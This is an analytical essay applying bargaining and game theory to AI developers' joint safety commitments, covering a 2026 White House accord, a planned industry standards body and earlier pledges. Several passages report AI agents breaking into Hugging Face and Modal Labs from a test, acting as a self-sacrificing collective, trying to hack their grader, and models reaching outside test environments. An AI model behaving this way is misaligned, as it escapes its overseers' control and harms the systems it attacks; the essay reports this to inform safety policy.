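The tactic can go badly wrong if both sides use it. If two bargainers post each other binding final offers at the same time, they may commit themselves to incompatible prices. In *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining*, Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008) studied negotiators who can make binding commitments at a small cost. They found three possible outcomes when such commitments never fail. In two, one side takes the entire gain from the deal, and in the third, conflict is highly probable.

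*Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2024) models negotiators who can back down from their demands but incur a penalty for doing so. They either make compatible demands and agree at once, or make incompatible demands and lose time before someone concedes. In such cases, Schelling advised helping an opponent find an excuse to concede, by showing that a moderate concession is consistent with the original demand. A group of developers that has demanded "independent audits" can make such a concession more easily than one that has named the auditor.

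### Which standard?

Parties that all want a common standard may still fight over which one to adopt. The political scientist Stephen Krasner described this problem in *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), a study of how governments dealt with radio, satellites and telecommunications. He found that governments were disagreeing over where to settle on the Pareto frontier, rather than being trapped in a prisoner's dilemma. The Pareto frontier is the set of outcomes where nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. Both equilibria in the battle of the sexes are on this frontier, since switching tests moves a point from one developer to the other.

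In Krasner's account, power decided the results. No government could allocate the radio spectrum alone, so governments created joint rules, which changed as national power shifted. They created no common regime for radio broadcasting or for observing the Earth from space, two areas where power was uneven and governments disagreed on basic principles. Farrell (2024), in *How the Battle of the Sexes sheds light on the battle*, points to a related argument by Jack Knight, who used such games to explain why power matters more to how social rules emerge than most economists think.

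An AI developer's power might come from having the most customers or the best testing staff. A company with such an advantage can keep its own test and wait for others to adopt it. Developers could also avoid a fight over whose test to use by combining their favourite tests into a compromise that suits nobody's models very well. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google may therefore find it easier to agree to create a standards body than to agree on what its first standard should contain.

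### Why a long future can delay a deal

In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) objected to sorting international problems into coordination games and prisoner's dilemmas, because most efforts at cooperation involve both. The parties must first bargain over which deal to adopt and then enforce it.

In Fearon's model, two states bargain over two possible deals. Each state prefers a different deal, but both prefer either deal to none. Both hold out, losing from the delay, until one gives in. Once they agree, they play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with grim trigger strategies, so a state that cheats gains only until the other detects it and stops cooperating for good.

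A deal is easier to enforce when states discount the future less, because a state that cheats loses future cooperation that it values highly. But a lower discount rate also gives a state more reason to hold out for better terms. If the better deal is worth one point a year more than the worse one, forever, then getting it is worth 5 points to a state with a discount rate of 20% a year and 20 points to a state with a rate of 5%. The more patient state also minds waiting less, which gives it another reason to hold out.

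In the equilibria with delay, neither state knows exactly when the other will give in, and each is always indifferent between conceding now and waiting a little longer. If the states don't settle immediately, the average wait is

(*x* − *y*) / (*r*[1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂ − (*x* − *y*)]).

Here *r* is the discount rate, and *x* and *y* are the first state's yearly payoffs from its preferred deal and the other deal. The second state's payoffs from them are 1 − *x* and 1 − *y*. The two states' yearly costs without an agreement are *c*₁ and *c*₂. Fearon's example sets *x* to 1, *y* to 0 and both costs to 5, which makes winning the contest 20% better than losing it. With a discount rate of 10%, the average wait for an agreement is one year.

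The table extends the example to other discount rates. Its last column applies Fearon's enforcement condition and assumes that a state that cheats earns 2 points a year until the other state responds.

| Discount rate | Average wait for a deal | Chance of a deal within a year | Longest detection delay that either deal can survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6 months | 86% | 6.3 years |
| 10% | 1 year | 63% | 12.5 years |
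| 5% | 2 years | 39% | 25 years |

Halving the discount rate doubles the detection delay that a deal can survive, but it also doubles the wait for the deal.

These waits come from the slowest equilibrium, and others are faster. The result also depends partly on assuming that only two deals are possible. If the parties know each other's preferences and can propose any compromise, bargaining models usually predict immediate agreement. Long standoffs can return if each side is unsure how much delay hurts the other, because a side can hold out to prove that delay hurts it little.

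Fearon's historical evidence is suggestive but can't isolate the effect of patience. Negotiators in the Kennedy Round made the key concessions only in May 1967, just before the US president's authority to negotiate ran out. Fearon argues that countries bargain so hard in trade rounds because they expect the results to bind them. The early Cold War arms race may have had a similar logic. In 1955 John Foster Dulles, the US secretary of state, wrote that the Soviet economy couldn't match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power without getting enough in return.

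The same reasoning applies to the developers choosing between two safety tests. Suppose the payoffs in their table are yearly, so that each gets 1 without a common test, 3 with its rival's test and 4 with its own. At a discount rate of 10%, Fearon's method gives an average wait of two and a half years in the slowest equilibrium, which is longer than the 18 months the unrestrained race takes in Gan's model. Developers might settle sooner if the first standard expired after a year, because less would depend on whose test they chose. But a short agreement would also deter cheating less, because a cheater would have less future cooperation to lose.

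When states are unsure how much the others suffer without an agreement, the one that suffers least holds out longest and is more likely to get its way. Among AI developers, this may be the company that is ahead or the one that thinks the danger is small. A joint position reached after a long standoff could therefore reflect the views of the least worried member.

### Six developers and one government

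In this invented example, six developers, A to F, are discussing a safety standard whose strictness can range from 0 to 10. If the standard bound all six, A would accept a strictness of at most 8, B and C at most 7, D at most 4, and E and F at most 3. The government wants at least 5.

If all six firms must consent, they can offer at most 3, so there is no deal, even though three of them would accept 7. Leaving out one reluctant firm doesn't help, because E and F both stop at 3. A majority vote would raise the offer only to 4, which is still too low, because four firms would have to agree and D, the fourth most willing, won't go above 4.

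Now suppose A, B and C make their own offer. They will accept 7, but only if the rule also binds D, E and F. If it doesn't, A, B and C each lower their maximum by three points, to 5, 4 and 4, because they fear losing ground to less restricted competitors. Their best joint offer is then only 4.

| Who must consent | Whom the rule covers | Strictest joint offer | Deal with the government? |
|---|---|---|---|
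| All six | All six | 3 | No |
| Any four | All six | 4 | No |
| A, B and C | Only A, B and C | 4 | No |
| A, B and C | All six | 7 | Yes, between 5 and 7 |

The deal in the last row needs someone who can bind companies that haven't consented, usually a government. D, E and F can still shrink the government's win-set by lobbying the legislature. They may also be right to complain of regulatory capture if A, B and C have chosen a standard that they already meet at little cost.

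The three-point reduction is an assumption, and a smaller reduction would change the result. If A, B and C lowered their limits by only two points, to 6, 5 and 5, they could offer the government a voluntary code at 5 without the others. A two-point reduction is more plausible if D, E and F are far behind. If F leads the race, a code without F would not cover the main source of danger, at least in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where only the leader's position creates risk.

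Hold-outs may become more flexible if they expect a deal to go ahead without them. Fearon notes that France and Germany raised the possibility of a free trade area between themselves when talks with Britain stalled during the bargaining over the Single European Act, a treaty on Europe's common market. If F expects A, B and C to write the rule with the government, it may accept 5 in exchange for a say in the details. Such a threat is much weaker against a company that the agreement can't do without.

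The government could instead offer the holdouts something in return for their agreement. Schelling points out that measures requiring unanimous agreement can often go ahead only as part of a package. If D, E and F would each accept 5 in return for faster permission to build data centres, all six could sign. Giving the same benefit to A, B and C would achieve nothing, because they already accept 5. Putnam likewise argues that side payments between governments matter for the votes they change, not for their total value.

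Unanimity also gives firms a reason to exaggerate. The lowest stated maximum sets the joint offer, so a firm that would accept 5 might claim that it can't go above 3. If the government's true minimum is 5, the bluff may prevent a deal that every firm would have accepted.

### Signs to look for

A joint position is more likely to help if the signatories state what they will do and what they need in return. A government can act on an offer such as "We will accept outside inspections if the law requires them of our competitors", but not on a refusal with no conditions. Such a refusal may still be justified if the proposed rule is bad.

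If a text's promises grew weaker with each new signature, the least willing members probably set the terms. The White House accord may be an example, since companies with very different interests support it and it contains no limits. But terms can also be vague because the parties doubt that they could enforce any deal. Fearon expects parties in that position to discuss how to make enforcement possible, sign something vague for political reasons, or not bargain at all. Serious work on monitoring is therefore an encouraging sign, even before the parties have agreed on a numerical limit.

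Public campaigning is harder to interpret. It can build the support a government needs, but Putnam warns that rallying constituents behind a demand may make them reject a later compromise. It is a bad sign if members denounce any softer version in advance, or if their representatives can't discuss one without consulting every member. A deadline that is hard to extend may help, as it did in the Kennedy Round. In the later Uruguay Round, the United States and the European Community let deadlines pass while each waited for the other to concede on farm subsidies.

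Some offers are also designed to be refused. According to Fearon, Dulles supported the 1955 "Open Skies" proposal for mutual aerial inspection as a way to divert public pressure for arms control while the United States continued an arms race in which it was doing well. A developer might similarly promise to accept a limit once every country has joined. The promise deserves more trust if the developer also supports the inspections that would let countries join safely.

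## What did the common position of 2026 achieve?

Between July and December 2026, the common position of the leading American AI developers grew from a staff petition into an accord with the White House. None of the six companies that signed the accord promised to slow down, although senior figures at four of them had publicly backed a slowdown less than three weeks earlier.

### A summer of preparation

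The idea of a joint standards body came before the petition. On 14 July, Hassabis proposed an American-led body that would examine frontier models before release and could slow the industry if necessary, as Constantin reported in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (2026). He modelled it on the brokers' body, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). He thought the industry would have to provide most of the money, because the body would need first-rate researchers and a lot of computing power for its tests.

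A week later OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. Its agents had also got into a second company, Modal Labs. According to Axios, Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. He later told a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to protect itself.

"Pacing the Frontier" appeared on 28 July and asked for help with "the technical and governance tools" of pacing, as quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). The request was modest, since a government could grant it without slowing any company down.

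There were 1,134 signatories on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to "deliberately pace" development* (2026) gave 1,273 on 30 July, and Willison (2026) gave 1,324 on 2 August. The total grew by only about 17% in five days, so the organisers had probably gathered most of their support before they published. Amodei signed, as did Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs its rival Safe Superintelligence. But most signatories were employees who had no power to commit their companies to anything.

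OpenAI's endorsement, which thezvi quotes, was cautious about timing. The company expected that "at some point in the future" AI development might accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. So in July, the developers agreed that somebody should prepare a way to slow AI development.

### Amodei's call to slow down now

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers had to start slowing the improvement of their models. He gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors. Second, the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a fanatical collective, sacrificing themselves for the group and trying to hack the system that graded them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire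 internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers).

He also explained why he had not supported earlier calls for a pause. He wrote that models in 2023 were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so researchers could have learned little from them about the dangers of later systems. He called current models a "gold mine" for such research. He thought developers could greatly reduce the risk if they gained an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities and used it for safety work.

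Amodei's plan had three steps, but he committed Anthropic to only one. The company would immediately and permanently admit embedded evaluators from organisations such as the AI testing group METR. The evaluators would check whether Anthropic followed its own safety practices, report incidents and examine training processes as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks, and he called on governments to require other frontier developers to do the same.

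In the next step, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". The last step was to try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Amodei also sought an antitrust waiver for safety talks among rivals. Chatbot subscribers soon sued the developers over their public support for slowing down.

The order fits the race models, since embedded evaluators could show each developer whether its rivals were pacing development. Evaluators also slow a developer much less than a limit would. Amodei didn't want the companies to wait for legislation. He wrote that they "can and should voluntarily work together to set standards", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

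Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been discussing a standards body before Amodei's essay came out, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three were working together. Amodei added a public demand for a slowdown.

### What the endorsements left out

Altman, Hassabis and Musk all backed the essay on the day it appeared, but they endorsed different parts of it.

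Altman came closest to matching Anthropic, though his reply set no limit on OpenAI's speed. He agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports.

Hassabis wrote in a post that "the direction is correct" but that the details needed work, and he pointed readers to his own proposal for a standards body. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reproduces the post. Hassabis had stopped running Google's AI efforts in August and now chairs Google DeepMind, so his support probably committed Google less than Altman's support committed OpenAI.

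Musk wrote "Dario is right", but added that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. This differs substantially from Amodei's position, because Amodei wanted to slow the improvement of the models, and an unreleased model can still help build its successor. The attack on Hugging Face also began inside a test, so withholding the models from the public would not have prevented it.

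Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* concluded that neither Altman nor Musk fully endorsed the plan in his reply. The four men agreed on a direction, and two of them agreed on embedded evaluators, but they did not agree on how much to slow down, what to measure or when to start.

### "Agree among yourselves first"

President Trump dismissed the warnings about AI as "hoaxes". He also rejected the slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Altman responded that Trump could win the Nobel Peace Prize. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, sided with the president, telling a conference on 14 September that the prospect of AI destroying humanity "is not grounded on science".

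White House officials had privately considered doing more, and had drafted an executive order to create a regulator run jointly by government and industry. The fullest account is 李 (2026), *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. 李 writes that the order stalled because Zuckerberg and Huang publicly opposed it. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, drew on the same reporting but wrote that the draft lacked support inside the administration. Both may be true, since the two executives could have influenced officials, but the information comes from anonymous sources and doesn't establish how much the executives' objections mattered.

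The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further. In the six-developer example above, the willing companies could make a strong offer only if the government would bind the others, but here the government wanted the offer first and did not promise to bind anyone. This is less of a problem for standards than for limits, because a company that adopts a good safety test loses less to its rivals than one that stops training.

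Other governments were more receptive. On 22 September, 21 countries and the European Union called for international oversight of frontier AI. The next day Altman told the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down and asked for national and international standards.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Two days after Altman's speech in New York, news was spreading of the three companies' own plan for a self-regulatory organisation, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). According to 李, SAFA would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, define what developers must do to fulfil the voluntary promises they have already made, and certify independent auditors.

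The founders were still discussing whether SAFA should test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, already does some testing, but some members of the working group doubted that it had enough resources. The founders had not decided how the two bodies would divide the work.

They also had to settle whom the rules would cover. Meta and many open-weight developers were not expected to face evaluation in the first round, although SAFA could include them later if their models became capable enough. SAFA would set that threshold. Some people in the industry feared that the arrangement would become a barrier to competitors, especially open-weight developers, who might have little say in the standards. The chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere made a similar complaint, writing that the dispute was over who writes the rules, "who gets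 to participate" and whose interests the rules protect.

Someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, an earlier industry safety group founded by the same three companies and Microsoft, raised a different doubt. They told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by creating a new organisation, which may not solve the problem.

SAFA would also lack some of FINRA's strengths. A federal regulator oversees FINRA, and most American brokers who deal with the public must join it. SAFA would have no such overseer, and its founders have not set out its enforcement powers. The reported plan also omits the power to slow the industry, which Hassabis had proposed in July.

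Candidates to lead SAFA included Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to Trump, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden. Choosing one of them could help SAFA survive a change of government. No launch announcement had appeared by early December. The original report described only a plan, though a news aggregator described the authority as already launched.

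### What the accord contains

On 29 September, five days after the report about SAFA, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name follows Trump's order that day for federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Several executives attended the meeting without signing, including Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

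The text fits on a single page. Its main commitments are four layers of control, which correspond only partly to what some of the signatories had been asking for:

| Subject | What some signatories had wanted | What the accord contains |
|---|---|---|
| Controls on models | Time to align and safeguard each model before moving on | Controls that monitor capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep models from hacking other systems |
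| Checks by staff | No prominent request | An internal team that makes sure the controls work and fixes problems |
| Checks by outsiders | Embedded evaluators with permanent, employee-like access | An external auditor or evaluator, with no set level of access |
| Oversight by the board | No prominent request | An independent board committee that receives the internal and external reports |
| Common standards | An industry body that tests models before release | Regular meetings to establish standards and best practices |
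| Speed | Limits on the rate of progress | Nothing |
| Compulsion | A legal duty on all frontier developers to admit evaluators | Voluntary promises, which it "may make sense" to put into law later |
| International work | A joint effort to build tools for pacing | Nothing |

The clause on outside checks comes closest to what Amodei and Altman had promised, but it is narrower. An embedded evaluator could watch training as it happens and report incidents, while an auditor under the accord assesses whether a company's controls "are operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). A company with lax controls could pass if they worked as designed. The companies may also use different auditors and methods, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes.

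The accord has no penalties. Trump told reporters that it was "morally binding" and that AI companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

A new government AI task force met on 15 October and created a working group on implementing the accord. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the group with the national cyber director. Clayton said the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing, as CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reports. The accord creates no new offence for them to pursue, but a company that lied to customers about its controls might break existing law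 on deceptive business practices.

Another official, Emil Michael of the Defense Department, is to work out ways for developers to notify the government of breaches and hacks. This could fill a gap in the accord's four layers, under which reports go only to a company's own board.

### The December deadlines

The accord had no timetable until 3 December, when officials met the six companies and set dates, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists:

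| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting in place controls that monitor alignment in critical areas |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for their controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

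These dates make the accord easier to judge. By January, outsiders can usefully ask each company who its auditor is, which they could not do in September. A company that has not hired one will have missed a deadline that its rivals may have met.

The order of the deadlines is odd, though, because a company may hire its auditor a month before it has minimum standards for the auditor to apply. The standards are also "internal", so each of the six companies could adopt a different minimum. The promise about board committees is the weakest, since the companies will only "aim" to hold those meetings. None of the milestones requires a company to publish what its auditor finds.

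The task force may have little time to enforce the timetable, because the administration set it up for 120 days. If that period began with its first meeting, it will end on 12 February 2027, twelve days after the last deadline, unless the administration extends it.

### Slowing down alone

The joint efforts produced promises about controls, but the clearest examples of slowing came from companies acting alone. OpenAI paused training in July after the Hugging Face attack. In November, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had pushed back its frontier model releases and delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks, according to Ya Libnan. Pretraining is the first and usually most expensive stage of building a language model, in which it learns from an enormous collection of text.

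Waiting six weeks is a real sacrifice for a company in a close race, but it is only about 6 to 12% of the extra "year or two" that Amodei had hoped for across the whole frontier. Nothing obliged Anthropic's rivals to wait as well. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, a leader that slows alone gains a short period of safety before its rival catches up.

The delay is also weak evidence of how Anthropic would behave under a joint limit, because the company may have had its own reasons to wait. Many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believed that their most powerful internal models could no longer be safely released, and some wanted to stop training new ones. A company in that position might wait even if it expected no rival to do the same.

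Embedded evaluators have spread more successfully. Anthropic committed to them on 12 September, OpenAI made the same commitment within hours, and seventeen days later all six signatories of the accord accepted some form of outside check. Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic's evaluators had begun work and that the accord had "advocated similar steps across the industry".

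Amodei attributes this kind of imitation to a "race to the top", in which companies copy good practices to attract staff and customers. Anthropic asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice influenced their choice, and he says those companies then become much more interested in that practice. He concedes that the method works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also accelerates the field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi thinks this approach does more harm than good, because Anthropic's example encourages others to race towards superintelligence while its own safety practices remain "woefully inadequate".

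The two measures place different burdens on the company that goes first. Evaluators take up staff time and may expose embarrassing problems, but they needn't delay a model, and the company benefits from their findings whatever its rivals do. A delay gives competitors more time. It is therefore unsurprising that an example was enough to get other companies to adopt some form of outside checking, but not to wait.

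### Did widening the group weaken the result?

The argument that the accord showed unity rests mainly on who signed it. SAFA would reportedly have left out Meta at first, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards. Within days of that report, he had signed a text that commits companies to meet and set standards together. He called it a starting point for industry-wide standards and welcomed that "every major American lab" had joined. This was a slight overstatement, since Microsoft and Amazon also develop models and did not sign. Even so, six companies that had spent the summer disagreeing made the same basic promises, and officials could now attach deadlines to them.

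It is less clear that the developers' common position produced the accord. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed incidents in which their models reached outside test environments, and the accord's clause on hacking directly addresses that problem. Those incidents could have pushed the companies and the White House towards an agreement even if Amodei had never written his essay. Trump's invitation probably mattered too, because Zuckerberg and Huang had little reason to sign a document drafted by three competitors.

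The accord's wording supports the view that a larger group weakened it. Zuckerberg had argued that each company should take responsibility for the safety of its own products, and the accord's opening takes almost the same position, stating that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". The four layers omit SAFA's planned rules on incident reporting and certified auditors. This is what one would expect when the most reluctant company has to consent.

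Widening the group doesn't explain the lack of a limit on pace nearly as well. The three companies behind SAFA had not agreed on one either, and Hassabis's proposed power to slow the industry had disappeared from their reported plans before the accord. Musk doubted that research would slow at all. Trump opposed a slowdown, and competition law was an obstacle to a private one. Without Meta and Nvidia, the remaining companies might have promised stricter audits, but they probably still wouldn't have made any commitment on pace.

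An even broader initiative followed on 4 December, when King Charles III launched the Dumfries House Principles for AI at Buckingham Palace. Executives from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon attended. The principles state that developers and deployers "should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms", and they are not meant to shape future regulation, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). They are vaguer than the accord, but the King was unlikely to obtain firm commitments because he has no power to regulate.

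The narrow and broad approaches could still work together if SAFA certified the auditors that the accord requires. If the six companies used SAFA's certification, the three founders could bring some of their stricter standards into the wider agreement. But Meta, xAI and Nvidia would have to accept auditors approved by a body their competitors designed, and so far nothing in the accord requires them to.

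## Have earlier joint commitments been kept?

AI developers signed three major joint commitments before the White House accord, and their behaviour afterwards gives some idea of how reliable such commitments are. Most leading companies published the documents they had promised. There is much less public evidence that they secured their models or let outsiders test them, and by mid-2026 four leading developers had weakened their promises to pause if a model became too dangerous.

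| | White House commitments | Seoul commitments | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Date** | July 2023 | May 2024 | July 2025 |
| **Companies** | 7 at first, 16 by July 2024 | 16 at first, later 20 | 26 at first |
| **Promise** | Eight promises on testing, security and public trust | Publish a safety framework, and stop if a model's risks can't be controlled | Document models, respect copyright and manage the risks of the most advanced models |
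| **Deadline** | None | Paris summit, February 2025 | Legal duties from August 2025 |
| **Enforcement** | None | None | Fines under the AI Act since August 2026 |

### Eight promises to the White House

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first White House commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed a year later. The July version covered only models more powerful than any then available, so a company with less advanced models could argue that the commitments did not yet apply to it. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best. Both were to last until regulations on the same issues took effect, and neither included a way to monitor compliance.

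In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions. Two researchers separately scored all 16 companies, using only documents the companies had released by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple scored lowest with 13%.

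The averages for each promise varied even more:

| Promise | Average score |
|---|---|
| Label AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Report publicly on models' abilities, limits and risks | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 55% |
| Share information about risks | 53% |
| Test models for dangerous behaviour | 35% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
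| Protect model weights | 17% or 23% |

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model. There are two figures for protecting weights because Wang and colleagues report conflicting scores for Palantir, a software firm. Their summary lists it among 11 companies that scored zero, but their results table gives it 100%. The average is 17% if Palantir scored zero and 23% if it scored 100%, and either would be the lowest for any commitment. The 92% for labelling is too high because companies that made no audio or image models could pass automatically. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 84%, which is still the highest average.

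The scores don't prove whether a company kept its word. Only one of the eight promises was about public reporting, and a company with excellent security might sensibly keep the details secret, so a company could score low without breaking a promise. The researchers also couldn't check whether staff followed the published policies, so a company with a high score may still have broken its promises. Nobody scored the companies before they signed, so the results can't show how much the commitments changed their behavior.

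Some companies also disagreed with the researchers about what the companies had promised, and the White House had never defined what would count as compliance. Meta said it had shared information about risks by publishing details of its models, but Wang and colleagues gave credit only for sharing that went beyond publication. Salesforce cited its payments to people who report security flaws but did not specify that the scheme covered its AI systems.

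### What the Frontier Model Forum does

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in the same month as the White House commitments. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. These six companies had the six highest scores in the White House study, averaging 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten.

About 3 of the 34 points between Forum members and the other companies come from the scoring itself. One of the 30 questions asked whether a company belonged to a group that shares information about risks. All six members passed, mostly because they belonged to the Forum, and only one other company did. Much of the remaining gap probably reflects the kind of companies that joined rather than the Forum's influence. The members are large developers with big safety teams, and the commitments suited them better than they suited companies that mostly use other developers' models.

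Wang and colleagues also found that the first seven signatories scored 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed in September 2023. This is almost the same as the finding about the Forum's members, because they are six of those first seven companies. The seventh, Inflection, scored only 37%, so signing early doesn't seem to have mattered much in itself.

The Forum has mainly helped its members to describe their work in common terms and learn from one another. It has published technical reports on putting safety frameworks into practice and a brief listing what they should contain. In March 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying new capabilities. A company has little reason not to take part in this kind of cooperation. Shared definitions are useful to everyone who adopts them, even those who would have preferred different ones, and warning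 others about a new form of attack usually does the sender little harm.

The Forum has not tried to audit its members, penalise them for breaking promises or limit how fast they develop models. Its record therefore provides little evidence about whether the same companies could enforce a shared limit.

### Safety frameworks after Seoul

The Seoul commitments came closer to a shared limit. Sixteen companies made them to the British and South Korean governments in May 2024, and four more joined later. According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company would publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to say how the company would assess severe risks, at what threshold it would consider them intolerable, and what it would do if a model reached that threshold. "In the extreme", the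 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below the threshold.

Each company chose its own threshold, so the result was closer to 20 separate limits than one shared limit. Companies could also change their approach later if they publicly explained why.

The deadline seems to have worked for many of them, since seven companies published frameworks in the five months before it and only one did in the ten months after. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counted only four companies with published frameworks in September 2024. Around the time of the Paris summit, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed 11 of the 20 signatories, although xAI's framework was still a draft. Another seven signatories had published nothing, and IBM and Samsung had published documents that covered only part of what they had promised. Nvidia's framework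 raised the total to 12 by March, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and it was still 12 in December.

The companies that missed the deadline came from several countries. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that none of the three Chinese signatories it lists had published a framework. France's Mistral hadn't either. One of the Chinese companies, Zhipu (now Z.ai), still had no published framework in the summer of 2026.

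Publishing a framework was not enough to keep the whole promise. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, judged that ten of the original 16 companies had failed to fulfil at least one part, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). The ten included Meta and xAI, which had both published something. The group graded no company above B− and gave six an F.

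Vague wording is a large part of the problem. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria and gave them low scores. The scores may partly reflect the field's youth, since the criteria came from older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. But they also found the commitments so vague that outsiders would struggle to predict what a company would do, or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its word. A paid outside reviewer could help by comparing a company's conduct with its framework. By May 2025 Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had promised to commission such reviews, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025).

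The promise to stop has fared worst. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (July 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their pledges to pause alone if a model approached a dangerous threshold. Some now made a pause depend on what competitors did. The race models would predict this retreat. The companies may not have technically broken the Seoul commitments, which allowed them to revise their approach. But a company can hardly promise never to develop a model whose risks it can't control if it would continue because its rivals were continuing.

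### How the EU Code divided developers

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, is binding. The Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them and have a copyright policy, and requires developers of the most advanced models to manage large-scale risks. A company that signs the Code can show that it obeys the Act by following the Code. A company that refuses to sign can choose another way to comply, but must still prove that it does, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains.

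The Code has separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and developers responded in three ways:

| Response | Developers |
|---|---|
| Signed the whole Code | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and others |
| Signed only the safety and security chapter | xAI |
| Did not sign | Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and others |

The signatures are listed in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Meta publicly refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. xAI supported the safety chapter but said that other parts of the Code would harm innovation and that the copyright rules went too far. A developer that accepts the safety terms of a joint standard may still refuse the whole package because of its other terms. The Commission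 kept xAI's partial support only because companies could sign one chapter at a time.

Companies that signed the EU code of practice could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The US government accused the European Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

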